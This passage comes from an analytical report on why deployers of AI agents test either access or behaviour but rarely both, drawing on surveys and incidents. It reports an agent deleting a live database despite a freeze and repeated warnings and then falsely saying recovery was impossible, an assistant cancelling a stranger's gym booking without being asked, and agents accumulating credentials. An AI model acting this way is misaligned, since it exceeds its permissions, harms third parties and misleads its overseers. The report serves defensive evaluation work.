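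A combined report is also limited in scope. This one leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, so it wouldn't cover a support agent that enters an order number as the refund amount. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of one test to say that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The company also drew on its experience with Claude Opus 4.6 before anyone there knew of the January incident. The incident was therefore missing from both kinds of evidence, and combining them couldn't make up for that.

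Anthropic wrote the report about its own model but planned to show the unredacted text to some outside reviewers. A full outside audit, as Brundage and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing*, could check whether a developer's risk report left out an important environment, such as one that a partner runs.

It still wouldn't find the copied payment key in the shop's log, because the proposal covers only developers. An AIUC-1 certificate might give the shop some information about the agent it bought, but the shop's own staff chose the 24-hour approval rule and gave the agent access to every customer's orders. Somebody has to examine the shop's systems to find those problems.

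## Why deployers often test only one

No known survey covers whether deployers examine both an agent's reach and its behaviour. Surveys that address parts of the question make it plausible that some deployers test only one, but do not show how common this is. They also suggest that many deployers do little systematic testing of any kind.

### What the surveys asked

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, focused on the 86 whose agents were in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Companies including Amazon, Google and IBM supported the research with gifts, and the respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks.

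Of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation, 74% had humans check the agent's output and 52% had another model do so. These checks mainly show whether the output is correct. They can catch an agent that misunderstands its task, but they don't show what it would do if it had an opportunity to misbehave, or what its credentials let it access. In the interviews, teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security. They got security indirectly, for instance by giving the agent read-only access.

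*AlphaEval* (2026) reports on 27 companies that make AI products. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating those products, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. Companies like these may test only containment or only alignment because that is all a busy developer thought to check.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) asked whether organisations had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them. The share that said yes rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% said they carried out such reviews periodically and 24% only once. According to AB magazine, the 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included academics as well as executives. The question covered only security, and it applied to all AI tools, not just agents.

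A survey by NeuralTrust, a security vendor, comes closest to covering both kinds of test. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports that 38% of organisations used access control to manage permissions and 19% did adversarial testing, while 25% had no controls specific to AI. Even if every organisation that did adversarial testing also used access control, that would leave

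38% − 19% = 19% of organisations

with access control and no adversarial testing. At least half of those that limited access therefore did not test how the system held up against an adversary. This is the best sign of one-sidedness in any of the surveys, but it is indirect. An organisation can use access control without ever testing it, and adversarial testing often looks for weaknesses to attack rather than at the model's own goals. The sample was also small. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) gives 164 respondents for one of its questions, and 19% of that would be about 31 organisations.

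Security vendors paid for most of the other recent surveys too. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, ran one for Aembit and another for Token Security. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes the first, and the news site The Paypers summarises the second. Economist Enterprise ran a third with support from Rubrik, according to a press release on AAP. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports a fourth.

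| Vendor that paid | Respondents | Finding or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | Nearly three-quarters agree that agents often get more access than necessary |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Nearly two-thirds had a security incident involving agents in the past year |
| Rubrik | More than 800 decision-makers who run live agents | 98% of organisations had a disruptive incident involving an agent |
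| Okta | 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers | Where agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do |

Alarming results can help the vendors that sponsor these surveys sell their products. The answers also reflect what people believe or remember, so they are weaker evidence than an inspection of the permissions. The sponsors' business may also partly explain why the surveys cover access much more than models' behaviour.

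### Two one-sided habits

Some organisations test the model but assume its environment is secure. Anthropic did so in its hacking evaluations, where it relied largely on one layer of defence. A deployer does the same on a smaller scale when it runs hundreds of practice conversations with an agent without checking what the agent's credentials give it access to. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that behavioural tests are necessary but don't establish whether there is enough evidence to deploy an agent for a defined purpose. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) argues that managers also need to know what an agent might do once it is connected to their systems and how quickly they can stop it.

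Other organisations review the agent's access but rely on the developer's published report for information about the model's behaviour. Okta's three questions fit this approach, because a company could answer all of them from its permission settings without learning what the agent tends to do with its access.

The developer's report often can't fill that gap because it describes the model, not the product built on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only four agents had a safety report of their own, and 25 disclosed no internal safety results. The Index warns that documents about the model alone may give buyers false assurance.

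MATS, a research programme, funded part of this work. The index covers developers, so it shows how little published evidence deployers had to rely on, but not what deployers tested themselves. Some developers may also have run tests they didn't publish.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but the agent still had enough access to delete the database.

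According to SaaStr, Lemkin's own company, the agent kept changing code during freezes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used a single database for development and live data, a possibility Lemkin's team had never considered.

Either kind of test could have revealed the danger. The team could have checked the agent's reach by adding a harmless record during development and looking for it in the live app. They could have checked its behaviour by declaring a freeze in a throwaway project and counting how often the agent broke it. If some of the ignored warnings came before the deletion, as SaaStr's account suggests, the team already had the result of the behaviour test. More warnings were unlikely to help, because they relied on the agent complying, which it had already failed to do.

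Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's agent now works with a development database, so its changes there don't directly alter live data. This separation protects live data regardless of why the agent makes a change. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a freeze.

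The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Separate databases don't prevent false statements like this one. SaaStr calls it deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on recovery, so the agent may have been mistaken. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had panicked, which is weak evidence of why it acted.

The Stack was more sceptical, noting that Lemkin hadn't published his full prompts, that "production" overstated what was a test project, and that Replit's beginner's guide described the recovery function he thought was missing. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how clear the instructions were. But the agent did have access to the production database, because Masad confirmed that it had deleted data there.

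### What deployers and developers cannot see

Each organisation sees only part of the agent, which may explain why some test only containment or only alignment. Deployers usually can't inspect a model's training, and 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models. Many can't read the model's full reasoning either. Staufer and colleagues found detailed records with visible reasoning for only 10 of the 30 agents they studied, and summaries for another six. Even AISI couldn't see GPT-5's full reasoning in its sabotage tests.

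This lack of access makes it harder to learn why an agent did something, but a deployer can still give the agent test tasks and observe its actions. The lack of access therefore better explains why a deployer's tests of behaviour are shallow than why a deployer runs none.

Developers can't see every permission a customer grants. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose customers build their own agents on its platform. HubSpot can't anticipate all the ways customers will use these agents, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. Seven of the 13 business platforms in the index documented optional safeguards but no sandboxing, so customers have to do much of the work of limiting their agents.

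Companies that control both the agent and its access make the same mistakes, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. In December 2025, an Amazon engineer was using Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, when one of Amazon's cloud services went down. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays accounts that Amazon employees gave the Financial Times, including one senior employee's description of the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the event affected only a tool for tracking costs, in one of its 39 regions. It blames misconfigured access controls rather than AI, and has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

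Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. That may be true, and it is a good reason to fix the access controls, but it leaves open why the tool took a disruptive action and whether it would do so again with the same access. An organisation that has to classify an incident as either an access problem or an AI problem may investigate only one of them.

### Different training and duties

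The technology writer Martin Alderson thinks safety and security specialists have different standards for when a problem is fixed. Safety work mostly makes bad behaviour less likely. In security, he argues, a fix for a known flaw has to work every time, and one that works 99.99% of the time leaves the flaw in place. A safety researcher could reasonably consider that rate a major success, but an attacker who makes a million attempts would still succeed about 100 times.

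This could explain why each group finds the other's evidence unconvincing. But Alderson bases his conclusions about AI companies on public statements and reports, and no known study compares how the two groups test agents. He also accepts that no whole system is completely secure, so his strict standard applies to individual repairs.

The explanation fits large organisations best. Help Net Security reports that responsibility for agents' access is fragmented in the companies surveyed, which makes it easy for two departments to each leave a test to the other. But in most of the companies in *AlphaEval*, developers did the testing on top of their main work. Many of these companies may have no safety specialist who could disagree with the security staff.

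### Useful agents need access

An audit can also produce unwelcome recommendations, such as removing permissions that make an agent useful. In experiments, narrow permissions have blocked some legitimate tasks. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of those who gave reasons for building an agent wanted higher productivity, while only 12% wanted to reduce risk. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, calls giving agents too much access for convenience a "structural security failure regardless of intent". He wrote the response for the Future of Life Institute, a policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI.

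Many teams accept limits on their agents. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Several of the teams they interviewed gave agents only read-only access or restricted interfaces. These teams did so mainly because agents were unreliable, so they may loosen these limits as models improve, even if no one has tested what the wider access would expose.

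Wanting a useful agent better explains why deployers grant wide access than why they skip tests. A deployer could audit an agent's access, learn how much damage the agent could do, and still decide the benefits justify the risk.

### Certificates, contracts and laws

Of the 30 agents in the index, all but five had a documented security or compliance certification. The documentation for half of the agents referred to a safety framework, such as a developer's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Staufer and colleagues, business platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security instead of tests of the agent. HubSpot's agent product, for example, has SOC 2 certification and has undergone a penetration test, but HubSpot published neither the test's method nor its results.

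SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover how a company protects data, including who has access to it. Neither requires testing what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. ISO 42001 certifies how an organisation manages AI, not how a particular agent behaves. A vendor's certificate also covers the vendor's systems, not the permissions a customer later gives the agent, so a deployer that relies on it may have tested neither the containment nor the alignment of its own agent. AIUC-1 is closer to what a deployer needs because it includes tests for unauthorised tool calls.

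Mallah considers the US government's general security frameworks a sound basis for access control and logging. But he objects that they assume that software has fixed weaknesses and predictable outputs. An organisation could follow them carefully and still have no reason to examine how an agent interprets an ambiguous request.

Contracts can be just as narrow. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed protect privacy through agreements that forbid the model's provider to train on their users' data. Such agreements don't limit what the agent does.

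The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts more emphasis on supervision. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as some that employers use to select job applicants, to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The article doesn't specifically require a containment audit or an alignment assessment. The Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity apply mainly to providers. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

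These requirements give deployers little reason to pay for both kinds of test. But no known study has asked deployers whether certificates or laws determined what they tested, so their influence is plausible but unproven.

### Whether to test reach first

A deployer with little time or money has good reasons to start by testing what an agent can access. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) points out that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks, depending partly on their access. The deployer also controls the permissions and can correct a bad one the same day, but it usually can't retrain the model.

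Testing reach also gives clearer answers for the effort. One attempt to open a forbidden record can reveal a missing limit, while even 300 clean trials of behaviour are consistent with a failure rate of 1%. There are probably missing limits to find, since only 8% of respondents in a Cloud Security Alliance survey paid for by the vendor Zenity said that agents never exceed their intended permissions. Mallah wants fixed limits outside the model to come first because an agent can't deceive a control that doesn't reason.

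The main objection is that agents can do harm with access they are supposed to have. CoSAI (2026), an industry group for AI security, discusses a personal assistant built on Claude that was booking a gym class for its user. The gym's booking system didn't check whose reservation a customer was cancelling. The assistant noticed this and, without being asked, cancelled a stranger's place. CoSAI argues that no sandbox would have stopped the assistant, because it used access it legitimately had.

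The gym's system didn't limit whose bookings the assistant could change, and a thorough audit should have found that gap. But the assistant's user had no authority to audit the gym, so the realistic protections were a model that leaves other people's bookings alone or software that requires confirmation before cancelling anything. A deployer whose agent works on other companies' systems is in the same position, so it has more reason to test the agent's behaviour than a deployer whose agent uses only internal systems.

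Mallah describes a harder case, in which an agent gradually collects data and credentials through actions that are each permitted. Checking each permission separately could miss this. He bases his concern largely on experiments with models rather than known cases in ordinary businesses, so a small shop can reasonably worry about wrong refunds first.

Starting with reach also doesn't have to mean neglecting behaviour, because a deployer can find common problems cheaply. If an agent mishandles 2% of its tasks, the chance that a random sample of 150 transcripts contains at least one example is:

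1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

One employee could read that many short customer chats in a few days, without access to the model's training. The method works only if the reader can recognise a bad decision, and it is of little use for finding rare ones. If the agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, the sample has only about a 1.5% chance of including it. For rare misconduct within an agent's permissions, most deployers still depend on the developer's assessment of the model.
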